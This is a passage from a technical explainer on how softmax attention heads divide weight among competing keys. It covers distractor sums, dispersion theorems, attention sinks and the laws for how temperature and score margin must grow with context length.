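# How an attention head's behaviour depends on the number and strength of competing keys

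## How an attention head divides its attention among keys

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. Most of its computation treats each position separately, but attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from the positions visible to it, and the model adds the result to that position's vector. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, eight in the original design from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that the heads' outputs add together, so it is reasonable to study one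 head alone.

An attention head's weights always sum to one, so the weight on a relevant position depends on how many other positions there are and how well their keys match the query. The same head can put nearly all its attention on the right word in a one-sentence prompt but spread it thinly over a long document.

### From vectors to weights

A head multiplies each position's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what would be relevant to the position, the key encodes what queries can match against, and the value encodes the information passed on if the position is attended to. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with every visible key. It does this by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Vaswani and colleagues then divide each dot product by the square root of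 the number of entries in the key vector. Their vectors had 64 entries, so they divided by 8. The result is called the score, or logit.

If two vectors have d independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more entries tend to produce scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores because they suspected that very large ones would leave the network with gradients too small to learn from. The divisor depends on the number of entries in the vectors and not on the number of keys, so it stays at 8 whether the head compares ten keys or ten thousand.

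Softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

weight of key j = exp(score of j / temperature) ÷ (sum of exp(score / temperature) over all visible keys)

The temperature divides every score before the exponential. Standard transformers leave it at 1. A lower temperature stretches the differences between scores and gives more weight to the highest-scoring key, and a higher one makes the weights more equal. The head's output is the sum of all visible values, each multiplied by its key's weight.

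Models that generate text from left to right set the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes those weights zero, so only a position's own key and earlier keys are visible to it. The tenth position has ten visible keys and the 4,096th has 4,096, so competition grows along a single prompt.

Elhage and colleagues distinguish where a head takes information from, which queries and keys determine, from what information it moves, which values determine. They describe the attention weight as a function of two tokens, the one attending and the one attended to, but add in a side note that it technically depends on every visible token because softmax normalises over all of them. This dependence is minor on a prompt of ten tokens.

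### The distractor sum

Let the target be the key that the head must attend to for the task to succeed, and let every other visible key be a distractor. A distractor's margin is the target's score minus its own. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the target's own exponential turns the numerator into 1 and the denominator into 1 plus one term for each distractor:

target's weight = 1 / (1 + distractor sum), where the distractor sum adds up exp(−margin / temperature) over all distractors

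Competing keys affect the target's weight only through this sum. Each competing key adds one term, which is larger the stronger the key is.

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, give nearly the same expression for passages of text. They group distractors by kind and write each kind's contribution as its number of tokens times exp(−margin), using the average margin for that kind. Using the average understates the sum when margins within a kind vary, because the exponential makes the few keys with the smallest margins contribute far more than their proportional share.

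### Sixteen keys and four thousand

Suppose that the temperature is 1 and the target's score is 6 higher than every other key's. Each distractor then adds exp(−6), about 0.0025. A lead of 6 is realistic for a fairly sharp head. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's Gemma models. The gap between a head's highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. The paper also proves that weights must disperse as keys accumulate.

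| Visible keys | Distractor sum | Target's weight | Target's weight at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, all distractors 6 behind | 0.037 | 0.96 | above 0.99 |
| 404, all distractors 6 behind | 1.0 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
| 4,096, all distractors 6 behind | 10.2 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 16, one distractor only 0.5 behind | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 4,096, one distractor only 0.5 behind | 10.8 | 0.085 | 0.72 |

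With 16 keys, the head's output is almost a copy of the target's value. With 4,096, the target gets nine per cent of the attention weight and the other keys share the remaining 91 per cent. If the other keys' values point in many directions and largely cancel, the head passes on a weakened copy of the target's value, but if they share a direction, their sum can outweigh it.

A single strong distractor lowers the target's weight by a similar amount in a short prompt. A distractor scoring 0.5 below the target adds exp(−0.5), about 0.61, to the sum, as much as about 245 weak keys. This reduces the target's weight in the 16-key prompt from 0.96 to 0.61. The same distractor has little effect in the long prompt, where the weak keys already receive most of the attention.

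*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of failure, in which either one distractor outscores the target or the softmax denominator grows although none does. They respond differently to temperature. Halving the temperature effectively doubles every margin, which removes nearly all the attention from the weak keys but leaves the close rival with more than a quarter of the total. If the rival scored above the target, a lower temperature would increase the rival's share.

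Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, starts from the same fraction and observes that a thousand dissimilar tokens add little to the denominator, while a handful of near-copies of the target can halve its weight. One distractor with exactly the target's score is enough to do this. The effect of the dissimilar tokens depends on the margin by which the target outscores them. At a margin of 10, a thousand of them add 0.045 to the denominator, counting the target's term as 1. At a margin of 6, they add about 2.5 and take more than two-thirds of the attention. Whether length is harmless to a head therefore depends partly on how low it scores irrelevant text.

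The ratio of two keys' weights is exp(difference of their scores / temperature), so it doesn't depend on any other key. In the example, the target's weight is about 403 times that of any single weak key, whether there are 16 keys or 4,096. Someone who checked only which key had the largest weight would therefore find the target in both the short and long prompts.

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) calls this property "odds independence" in choices among options, meaning that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. It is equivalent to an axiom that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Softmax satisfies the axiom, and Luce proved that any rule that satisfies it and gives every option some probability must have the softmax form for some set of scores. Under any such rule, adding an option reduces the other options' shares but leaves the ratios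 between them unchanged.

The ratio stays constant only if both scores do. In the first layer, a key reflects little beyond its own token and position. From the second layer on, queries and keys also contain information that earlier heads wrote into the vectors, a dependence that Elhage and colleagues analyse at length. Adding text to a prompt can therefore change the target's score as well as add terms to the sum, and the arithmetic above accounts only for the added terms.

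### Attention sinks

Because the weights must sum to one, a head has no direct way to attend to nothing. Trained models commonly develop an attention sink, a position (usually the first token) that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. In the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the sink as a reservoir for attention that does not go to any relevant key. They count a position as a sink only when its weight is large relative to the little information it carries.

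The first token can take a large share of attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement on a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token took 46.7 per cent of attention on average across layers, and 83 per cent in one layer. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. These made up 46 per cent of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78 per cent of the 16,128 heads in the 405-billion-parameter model.

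Sum-to-one normalisation appears to cause attention sinks, at least in small models. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) reports training a single head on a task that requires a response only at a trigger token. At every other position, the head put nearly all its weight on the first token. When the experimenters replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not force the weights to sum to one, accuracy stayed comparable and the sink did not form. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are also useful because they limit how much the positions' vectors blend into one another. In their training runs, models of about 120 million parameters formed essentially no sink with contexts of 128 tokens and much stronger sinks with longer contexts.

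One head in Gemma 7B, for example, attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues found that the first token's value vector was the shortest in the prompt and the apostrophe's was the longest. Attention to the first token therefore adds almost nothing to the output, so the head is nearly inactive when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

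A sink adds one more term to the distractor sum at every length, and in a short prompt it can be by far the largest. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that a sink whose value is near zero also acts as a gate: the head's output equals the average over the remaining tokens multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. Adding keys dilutes the sink's weight just as it dilutes a target's. Suppose the sink replaces the target in the example, leading every other key by 6, and the prompt contains nothing relevant. With 16 keys, the sink holds 0.96 of the attention and the head outputs almost nothing, but with 4,096 keys, the sink holds only 0.09 and the head outputs an average of irrelevant values at almost full strength.

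Some designs make the sink explicit. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes a learned constant added to the softmax denominator, so that a head whose best scores fall below the constant emits only a small output. The weights on real tokens then sum to less than one. In ordinary models, the sink makes measurement harder because when the target's weight is low, the attention may have gone to distractors or to the sink. Liu, for example, leaves the sink in. Removing it and rescaling the remaining weights would raise the target's weight without changing the ratio of that weight to any distractor's.

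### A head's causal role, and the prompts behind it

A large attention weight shows where a head draws information from, but not whether the rest of the model uses it. Researchers measure a head's causal role, meaning its contribution to the model's output, by changing or removing its activity. Ablation removes the head's output by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average over many texts. Patching replaces the output with the one the same head produced on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with some activations taken from "The Louvre is in", then checking how far the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris. *HydraHead* (2026) counts a head as causally necessary for a behaviour if patching in activity from an altered prompt greatly reduces the correct answer's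 lead.

The prompts in such experiments are usually short. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) removed each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, one at a time. Each prompt consisted of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct continuation was the fourth word. Huang then took the five heads with the largest effects on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads took away about a third of the correct word's probability on average, compared with about three per cent for randomly chosen heads. The ranking of all the heads was almost the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.97. These results are good evidence of a repeatable effect on prompts of this form. But every prompt was eight tokens long, so no head had more than eight keys to attend to when the model predicted the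 answer.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) calls relatively short contexts typical of interpretability research and describes contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge. Exceptions include the research on retrieval heads cited in *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025), which identified these heads by their part in fetching information from far back in a text. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching results in general apply only to the distribution of prompts used to obtain them. Philosophers of causation use the term "stability" for how far a role keeps holding as background conditions change, and for an attention head those conditions include the other keys.

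A short prompt can also fail to show whether a target's lead over the other keys is large enough for a long prompt. With eight visible keys and a temperature of 1, a target whose score leads the others by 6 receives a weight of 0.98, and one that leads by 10 receives 0.9997, so the head's output is practically the same. With 4,096 keys, the first target's weight is 0.09 and the second's is 0.84.

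## Theorems on why attention cannot stay sharp as keys are added

In the worked example with a lead of 6, the target's weight fell from 0.96 to 0.09 as the number of keys rose from 16 to 4,096. Veličković and colleagues proved that this happens to any softmax head whose scores stay within fixed limits, and that the scores of an ordinary transformer stay within such limits.

### The dispersion lemma

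Suppose a head has n visible keys and every score lies between a lowest value m and a highest value M that do not depend on n. The spread is M − m. Each key's weight is a fraction, so bounding the numerator and denominator separately is enough to bound the weight.

1. The top of the fraction is exp(score / temperature), which is at most exp(M / temperature).
2. The bottom is a sum of n such terms. Each is at least exp(m / temperature), so the sum is at least n × exp(m / temperature).
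3. Dividing the largest possible top by the smallest possible bottom gives exp(spread / temperature) / n.
4. Dividing the smallest possible top by the largest possible bottom gives exp(−spread / temperature) / n.

Every weight therefore satisfies

exp(−spread / temperature) / n ≤ weight ≤ exp(spread / temperature) / n

Both limits halve when the number of keys doubles. Whatever level one picks, every weight eventually falls below it, including the target's.

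Adding keys shrinks the existing weights but leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so they don't become equal. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) defines dispersion through entropy, which is zero when one key has all the attention and log n when all n keys have equal shares. It shows that under softmax, entropy divided by log n approaches 1 as n grows. This convergence can be extremely slow. At a temperature of 1, the upper limit on each weight guarantees only that the normalized entropy is at least 1 − spread / log n. For a spread of 5.69, the average in Gemma 2B, this lower bound is 0.32 at 4,096 keys and 0.52 at 128,000. It reaches 0.9 at about 5 × 10²⁴ keys.

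Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2025), in *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, study the same limit in terms of the head's output. For tokens drawn from a suitable fixed distribution, the output over n tokens converges to an infinite-token limit, with an error of at most a constant divided by the square root of n. The constant grows exponentially with the size of the region the vectors occupy, so the bound has little practical value for large regions.

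### Why a transformer's scores stay within limits

The lemma matters mainly because scores cannot keep growing as a text gets longer. Veličković and colleagues proved this for transformers built from continuous layers and softmax attention over a finite vocabulary.

A finite vocabulary gives finitely many input vectors, which all fit inside some closed, bounded region. A continuous layer that acts on each position separately maps such a region to another closed, bounded region. An attention layer outputs weighted averages of value vectors, which stay within the convex hull of those vectors. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that all queries and keys are bounded, so their dot products are too, with limits that depend on the model's parameters and not on the number of tokens. The lemma therefore applies to every head that attends to the whole context, and once n exceeds exp(spread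 / temperature) / ε, all the head's weights are below ε.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, don't change this, since the sum of two bounded vectors is bounded. Rotary position embedding, a widely used scheme that encodes position by rotating queries and keys, doesn't change it either. Rotation preserves a vector's length, so the dot product of a rotated query and key still can't exceed the product of their original lengths.

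Veličković and colleagues also show how dispersion leads to wrong answers. Suppose a model with one head must name the largest item in a set, and the set has one large item followed by many copies of a smaller one. When the large item's weight drops below the precision of the computer's arithmetic, the head's output is the same as for a set without the large item. The model then gives the same answer for both sets and must be wrong about one. This happens even if the large item's weight decays more slowly than the others, as long as it tends to zero.

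Dispersion in one layer can also affect the next. If every head in a layer averages all positions equally, and the model has neither residual connections nor a mask on later positions, all positions end up with the same vector and the next layer's spread is zero. Real language models have both, so the vectors at different positions can still differ in later layers, which may even widen the spread again.

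### What the theorem permits at real lengths

The upper limit exp(spread) / n is too loose for short contexts. At a spread of 5.69 and 16 keys it equals 18.5, although no weight can exceed 1. The distractor sum gives a better one. No distractor can trail the target by more than the spread, so at a temperature of 1 each adds at least exp(−spread) to the sum, and

target's weight ≤ exp(spread) / (exp(spread) + n − 1)

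A head reaches this maximum only if the target has the highest score and every distractor ties for the lowest.

Veličković and colleagues measured spreads from 2.28 to 14.78 across the heads of Gemma 2B, with a standard deviation of 2.05, and from 0.09 to 32.74 across the heads of Gemma 7B. The table shows the highest weight possible at some of these spreads.

| Spread | Highest possible weight, 4,096 keys | Highest possible weight, 128,000 keys | Keys at which it falls to one half |
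|---|---|---|---|
| 2.28 (Gemma 2B, smallest) | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 11 |
| 5.69 (Gemma 2B, average) | 0.07 | 0.002 | 297 |
| 7.74 (one standard deviation above average) | 0.36 | 0.02 | 2,300 |
| 14.78 (Gemma 2B, largest) | 0.998 | 0.95 | 2.6 million |
| 32.74 (Gemma 7B, largest) | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | over 160 trillion |

A head with the average spread cannot single out one key in a text of 4,096 tokens, but the head with the largest spread in the same model could do so in a text as long as a book. Under the theorem, both heads eventually fail as keys are added, but the length at which each fails depends exponentially on its spread. An average over heads is therefore a poor guide to the few sharp heads that interpretability researchers usually study.

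*Learning Less Is More* (2026) solves the same inequality for the spread, showing that a weight of 1 − ε on one of n keys requires a spread of at least log((n − 1)(1 − ε) / ε). A weight of 0.9 requires a spread of at least 4.9 with 16 keys, 10.5 with 4,096 and 14.0 with 128,000.

The Gemma figures come from a single text at a single length, and spread may change with both. A longer text has more keys, so unusually high or low scores are more likely. Vasylenko and colleagues note that, for independent scores from a normal distribution, the expected spread grows in proportion to the square root of log n. At that rate, a spread of 5.69 at 4,096 keys would become about 6.8 at 128,000, and the highest possible weight there would be 0.007, compared with 0.002 if the spread stayed at 5.69. Weights would still shrink toward zero as keys are added, because a weight can hold steady only if the spread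 grows as fast as log n.

A large spread in scores also doesn't mean that the target scores far above the competing keys. The highest score may belong to an attention sink and the lowest to a token that is easily distinguished from the target.

### Why a large spread needs large parameters

A head can postpone dispersion by widening its spread, but its parameters limit how far it can go. A score is the length of the query times the length of the key times the cosine of the angle between them. The query matrix can stretch a vector by at most a certain factor, its largest singular value, and the same holds for the key matrix. Veličković and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 combines these facts:

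spread ≤ 2 × (query matrix's largest stretch) × (key matrix's largest stretch) × (length of the vector that attends) × (length of the longest vector attended to)

The factor of 2 appears because the cosine can range from −1 to 1. Many transformers apply layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, just before computing queries and keys. In those models the vectors' lengths can't grow much, so a wider spread must come mainly from the two matrices.

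Training puts limited pressure on a head to enlarge its parameters. Once softmax is sharp on the training texts, the gradient that would push irrelevant scores lower nearly vanishes. Noise in the training data also discourages extreme parameters. Veličković and colleagues offer both as possible reasons for the modest spreads in Gemma. They warn that forcing parameters to be large promotes overfitting and makes the wrong key more likely to get the highest score.

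### Tasks that a single token decides

The argument from bounded scores is older than the dispersion theorem. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) used it to study PARITY, the task of deciding whether a length-n string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Changing any one symbol changes the correct answer. Hahn proved that in a softmax transformer, changing one symbol other than the last moves the final output by at most a constant divided by n.

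The proof follows the change through the layers. The vector at the altered position may change by a fixed amount. Other positions receive that change only through attention, and if scores lie between −A and A, no weight exceeds exp(2A) / (n − 1). Repeating this step over a fixed number of layers multiplies the constant, but the effect on other positions still shrinks as 1/n. On long strings, the model therefore gives nearly the same probabilities after an even number of 1s as after an odd number, and its predictions become no better than chance.

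Hahn also analysed hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring key. This avoids dispersion, but strong distractors can still capture the heads. Fixing a small fraction of the symbols can capture the heads so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the symbols left free.

Hahn stresses that these results are asymptotic. For any maximum input length, a transformer can solve PARITY perfectly up to that length, but its parameters, or its number of heads and layers, must grow with that maximum.

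Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, showed that a transformer can still answer correctly when the effect it relies on vanishes as the string grows. They constructed one that decides PARITY correctly at every length, although its confidence falls towards chance. They did the same for FIRST, the task of deciding whether a string starts with a 1. In the FIRST construction, the first symbol's attention score exceeds every other score by c, so its weight is exp(c) / (exp(c) + n − 1), the highest that a spread of c allows. All other positions have values of exactly zero, so the output shrinks as the string grows but keeps the correct sign.

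A trained model is unlikely to have values of exactly zero, so Chiang and Cholak also examined a version in which every 1 in the string pushes the output up and every 0 pushes it down. This version is guaranteed to be correct only while c exceeds log(n − 1), that is, while the first symbol's weight is above one half. With c = 6, it can fail from 405 keys onwards, for instance on a 1 followed entirely by 0s. Random strings are much easier because the 0s and 1s mostly cancel. Their typical imbalance grows only as the square root of n, and it matches the first symbol's contribution at about 160,000 keys. The other keys can therefore distort the head's output by very different amounts in two texts of equal length, even when the target's weight is the same.

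Chiang and Cholak point out that Hahn's lemma does not by itself imply failure on longer strings. A transformer fails on them if the lead it learned is only big enough for the training lengths, and transformers they trained on short strings did make such errors.

### Attention as a selector of finite resolution

*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) extends the lemma from softmax to any rule that applies a smooth, positive function to each score and divides by the total, provided that the function doesn't depend on the number of keys, n. If scores are bounded, all weights shrink in proportion to 1/n. The paper describes attention as a selector with finite resolution, which can separate a small group of tokens from the rest but not a large group.

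They tested this on the 144 heads of GPT-2, using chapters of *War and Peace*. For each head, they added up the weighted vectors of the N tokens with the largest weights and measured how far the sum lay from the weighted vectors of all the other tokens. Once N reached about six per cent of the context (some 60 tokens out of 1,024), these distances were statistically indistinguishable from those expected for N tokens picked at random. In a second test, only 70 to 85 per cent of the selected tokens lay closer to the sum than every unselected token did. The theory behind the second test assumes that token vectors are scattered evenly over a sphere, but real token vectors may not be.

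Distances of this kind are a weak guide to how many tokens a model needs to predict text well. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, kept only the N highest-weighted tokens at every head of nine pretrained models and measured how much worse the models predicted text. As N varied, stronger geometric separation often went with worse predictions. The N needed to keep the prediction loss within five per cent of its original value rose as the context grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, but fell as a fraction of the context.

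*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports similar growth in Llama-3.3-70B, where the smallest number of positions that together hold 95 per cent of the attention rose from about 32 at 2,000 tokens to about 140 at 32,000. This is roughly a fourfold increase, but it would have been 16-fold if the added text had the same mix of scores as the existing text. This suggests that the added text scores lower overall or that the top scores rise with length. Either would make real heads disperse more slowly than a calculation with fixed margins predicts. However, the count includes attention sinks, so it doesn't show how many positions are relevant.

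### Which heads escape the theorem

A head that attends only to a window of recent tokens never has more keys than the window holds, so its weights stop shrinking once the window is full. With a window of 4,096 tokens, a head whose spread is average for Gemma still has a top weight of at most 0.07. Veličković and colleagues add that even a local head can have more keys than it had in training.

Other designs limit the number of competitors by score instead of position. *DashAttention* (2026) proves that softmax over only the k highest-scoring keys does not disperse. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that entmax, an alternative to softmax that gives exactly zero weight to keys below a threshold, can stay concentrated if the number of keys above the threshold grows slowly enough. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) reaches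 a similar result by assuming a cap on the number of relevant keys and bounding the expected number of irrelevant ones that pass its threshold. All these methods remove only weak distractors, because a strong distractor passes the same threshold as the target.

Position biases can break the assumption that scores have a fixed lower limit. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty from each score proportional to the key's distance from the query. With a penalty of 0.1 per position, an endless run of otherwise equal keys adds as much to the softmax denominator as about 10.5 keys without a penalty. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version. If scores fall by at least γ with every step away from the target, the head's output differs from that of hard attention by at most 4 × exp(−γ) times the largest value, at any sequence length.

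That guarantee holds only if the peak is at the target, but ALiBi's penalty is lowest at the current position. In this example, a target 100 positions back would lose 10 points of score. Godavarti (2026), in *Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?*, trained small transformers with several position schemes and found that those using only rotation eventually predicted text worse as contexts grew, while those using ALiBi performed about the same. This is good evidence that a distance penalty controls the total weight of far-off keys, but not that the model can still find a distant target, because a model can predict most text well from nearby words.

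Discontinuous layers also fall outside the theorem, though a discontinuity can prevent dispersion only if it lets scores grow without limit. Yang and colleagues show that a head can compute 1/n by averaging over all positions. A later layer that could invert this number exactly would produce n, and scores built from n could grow fast enough to prevent dispersion. Layer normalisation is discontinuous where all of a vector's entries are equal, but only without the small constant that implementations add to its denominator. Chiang and Cholak used the version without the constant to restore their models' confidence at every length. Its output is still bounded, so the attention weights disperse anyway, and the normalisation recovers the faint signal that remains after the head has averaged. With the usual constant in place, confidence again declined as strings grew.

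The lemma also assumes a fixed temperature, so multiplying scores by log n escapes it.

Unnormalised attention does not force weights to sum to one. Sigmoid attention, for instance, computes each key's weight from that key's score alone, so adding keys does not reduce the target's weight. However, the total interference from distractors still grows with length unless their weights are exactly or very nearly zero. Suppose each key's weight were the exponential of its score minus the target's score, without any division. In the example with 4,096 keys and a lead of 6, the target would contribute 1 and the distractors 10.2 in total, the same proportions as under softmax.

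Finally, a dispersed head may still produce the right output. The gap between the output and the target's value is

output − target's value = sum over distractors of weight × (distractor's value − target's value)

A distractor that carries the same value as the target contributes nothing to this gap, however much attention it receives. If a document states a fact twenty times and the relevant keys all carry the same answer, it doesn't matter how the head divides its attention among them. Some heads depend on diffuse attention. The first layer of Chiang and Cholak's PARITY model, for example, attends equally to every symbol to compute the proportion of 1s.

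Experiments that delete low-weight keys can also be misleading when the keys have identical values. Mudarisov and colleagues (2026) show that keeping only the top N keys at their original weights shrinks the head's output even when every key carries the same value. The N needed to preserve the output then grows with context length, even though there is nothing more to retrieve. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one removes this effect, and in their experiments it often reduced the required N substantially.

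## Theories of how large a lead the target needs over its competitors

As a text gets longer, a head can keep attending to its target only if the target's lead over the distractors grows, or if the temperature falls so that the same lead has more effect. How fast either must change depends on how the distractors' scores are distributed. Theorists have derived three growth laws, each from a different distribution.

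One result holds for any distribution. If each of N distractors trails the target by at least some margin, the distractor sum is at most N × exp(−margin / temperature). *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a paper on transformers that infer the rules of cellular automata from examples, solves this for the margin. Attention off the target stays below ε once

margin ≥ temperature × log(N / ε)

At a temperature of 1, this nearly equals the minimum spread that such a weight requires. A margin this large is always sufficient, but it can be far more than necessary because the calculation treats every distractor as if it were as strong as the strongest one.

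### Equally similar competitors

The calculation is nearly exact when all distractors have the same score. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, analyse this case. Each of their n tokens has a similarity of 1 with itself and ρ with every other token. A token attends to all n tokens, so it acts as its own target and leads each distractor by 1 − ρ. They set the inverse temperature (1 divided by the temperature) to γ log n, where γ is a constant. The distractor sum is then about

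n × exp(−γ log n × (1 − ρ)) = n^(1 − γ(1 − ρ))

The exponent changes sign at γ = 1/(1 − ρ). Below this boundary, the sum grows without limit and every weight approaches 1/n, so the head averages all the tokens. Above it, the sum shrinks to zero and each token attends only to itself. At the boundary, half of each token's attention goes to itself. If ρ is 0.5, the boundary is at γ = 2, so the inverse temperature there is 13.8 for a thousand tokens and 27.6 for a million.

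The switch is abrupt only in the limit of infinite length. With γ 20 per cent below the boundary, the target's weight is 0.20 for a thousand tokens and 0.06 for a million. With γ 20 per cent above it, the weights are 0.80 and 0.94, respectively.

Chen and colleagues regard both sides of the boundary as failures, since a token that attends only to itself gets no information from the others. But the upper side is desirable for a head that has to fetch one item, provided that the target has the highest score.

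The required sharpness still grows as log n when the similarities vary within a fixed range, and also when each token has a group of closer competitors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tokens have a similarity of 0.9 with the attending token and the rest have 0.2. By the formulas in the paper's appendix, attention narrows to the close group once γ passes about 0.7, but to the single target only once γ passes 5. Without the close group, 1.25 would be enough, so these strong distractors quadruple the sharpness needed.

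Some models apply this law by multiplying scores by log n divided by the log of the training length. *Spread Too Thin* (2026), which studies image models run at higher resolution than in training, derives the multiplier that keeps the top key's weight unchanged when the same distractor scores repeat k times. If all the distractors score equally, the multiplier is 1 + (log k) / lead. This matches the usual rule only when the lead equals the log of the number of distractors in training, and at a temperature of 1 a key with that lead holds exactly half the attention. If the number of distractors grows from a thousand to a million, a head with that lead needs its scores doubled, but a head whose target leads by 12 needs a multiplier of only 1.58. A single multiplier for the whole model will therefore be too strong for some heads and too weak for others.

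### Random scores and the strongest distractor

Real distractors' scores vary, and a larger set is more likely to include a very high one. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* models this by drawing N distractor scores independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The target's lead is now its score minus the average distractor score.

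A single distractor that ties with the target limits it to at most half the attention, so the target can keep more than half only if all N distractors score lower. The probability of this is Φ(lead / σ)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable is below the point x standard deviations above its mean. For a lead of 3σ, the probability is 87 per cent with 100 distractors, 26 per cent with 1,000 and roughly one in a million with 10,000.

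The theorem turns this probability into a ceiling on accuracy by assuming that the model does no better than some base rate when the target's weight is below a threshold. Keeping the ceiling high as N grows requires

lead ≈ σ × √(2 log N)

plus a correction that stays bounded. This comes to about 3.0σ for 100 distractors, 4.3σ for 10,000 and 5.3σ for a million. The formula runs slightly high at these sizes, since the largest of N normal scores averages 2.5σ, 3.9σ and 4.9σ.

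A related calculation gives the second growth law. As N increases, the highest scores get closer together, and the typical gap between the top two is about σ / √(2 log N). The inverse temperature then need only grow as √(log N) for attention to concentrate on a few top keys. No key is designated as the target in this version, so attention concentrates on whichever keys score highest. Chen and colleagues include a short derivation to explain why Giorlandino and Goldt, who had modelled scores as Gaussian, reached a different law from theirs.

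### Adding up all the distractors

The extreme-value bound considers only the strongest distractor, but softmax adds up all of them. At a fixed temperature, many moderate scores can outweigh a few extreme ones, which makes the bound too lenient. The required lead follows in three steps, writing τ for the temperature:

1. For a normal score Z with standard deviation σ, the average of exp(Z / τ) is exp(σ² / (2τ²)). The N distractors therefore add about N × exp(σ² / (2τ²)) to the softmax denominator.
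2. The target adds exp(lead / τ).
3. The target holds half the attention when these are equal. Taking logs and multiplying by τ gives

lead ≈ τ log N + σ² / (2τ)

The first term grows with the number of distractors and the second with the variation in their scores. The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the lead given by this formula is at least σ√(2 log N), the extreme-value bound. It equals the bound only when the two terms are equal, at τ = σ / √(2 log N).

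The table gives the lead needed for half the attention when σ is 1.

| Distractors | Extreme-value bound | Lead needed at temperature 1 | Lead needed at temperature 0.5 | Temperature at which the bound is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 9.7 | 5.6 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 14.3 | 7.9 | 0.19 |

A temperature of 1 is probably high for a typical head. If scores in Gemma 2B were normally distributed, the average spread of 5.69 that Veličković and colleagues measured over about 4,000 tokens would imply a standard deviation of about 0.8. The extreme-value bound would then be enough only at a temperature near 0.2. At a temperature of 1, the target would have to score about 8.6 above the average to hold half the attention, but the highest score in such a head would be less than 3 above it.

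At very low temperatures, the formula errs in the other direction. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) explains why by treating attention as a random energy model, which in statistical physics describes a system with many randomly drawn energy levels. The average of exp(Z / τ) comes mostly from scores near σ²/τ. When τ falls below σ / √(2 log N), N draws are unlikely to include a score that high, so the average no longer describes a typical context. The few largest terms then make up most of the actual distractor sum, and the required lead stays at about σ√(2 log N) however far the temperature falls. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, uses the same two-part formula and proves that it is exact in the limit of many distractors.

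The first two laws are consistent because both require the lead divided by the temperature to grow at least as fast as log N. With equally similar competitors, the lead is fixed, so the inverse temperature must grow as log N. With Gaussian scores and the best choice of temperature, the lead and the inverse temperature each grow as √(log N), so their product grows as log N. If the temperature stays fixed, the Gaussian model also requires a lead that grows as log N. In the Gaussian model, if the target leads by clearly less than σ√(2 log N), a distractor probably scores higher, and no temperature can correct that.

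### Random keys on a sphere

*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the query as a fixed point on the unit sphere in d-dimensional space and the n keys as random points on the sphere's surface, which has d − 1 dimensions. A key's score is the cosine of its angle with the query. As the context grows, the nearest keys get closer to the query.

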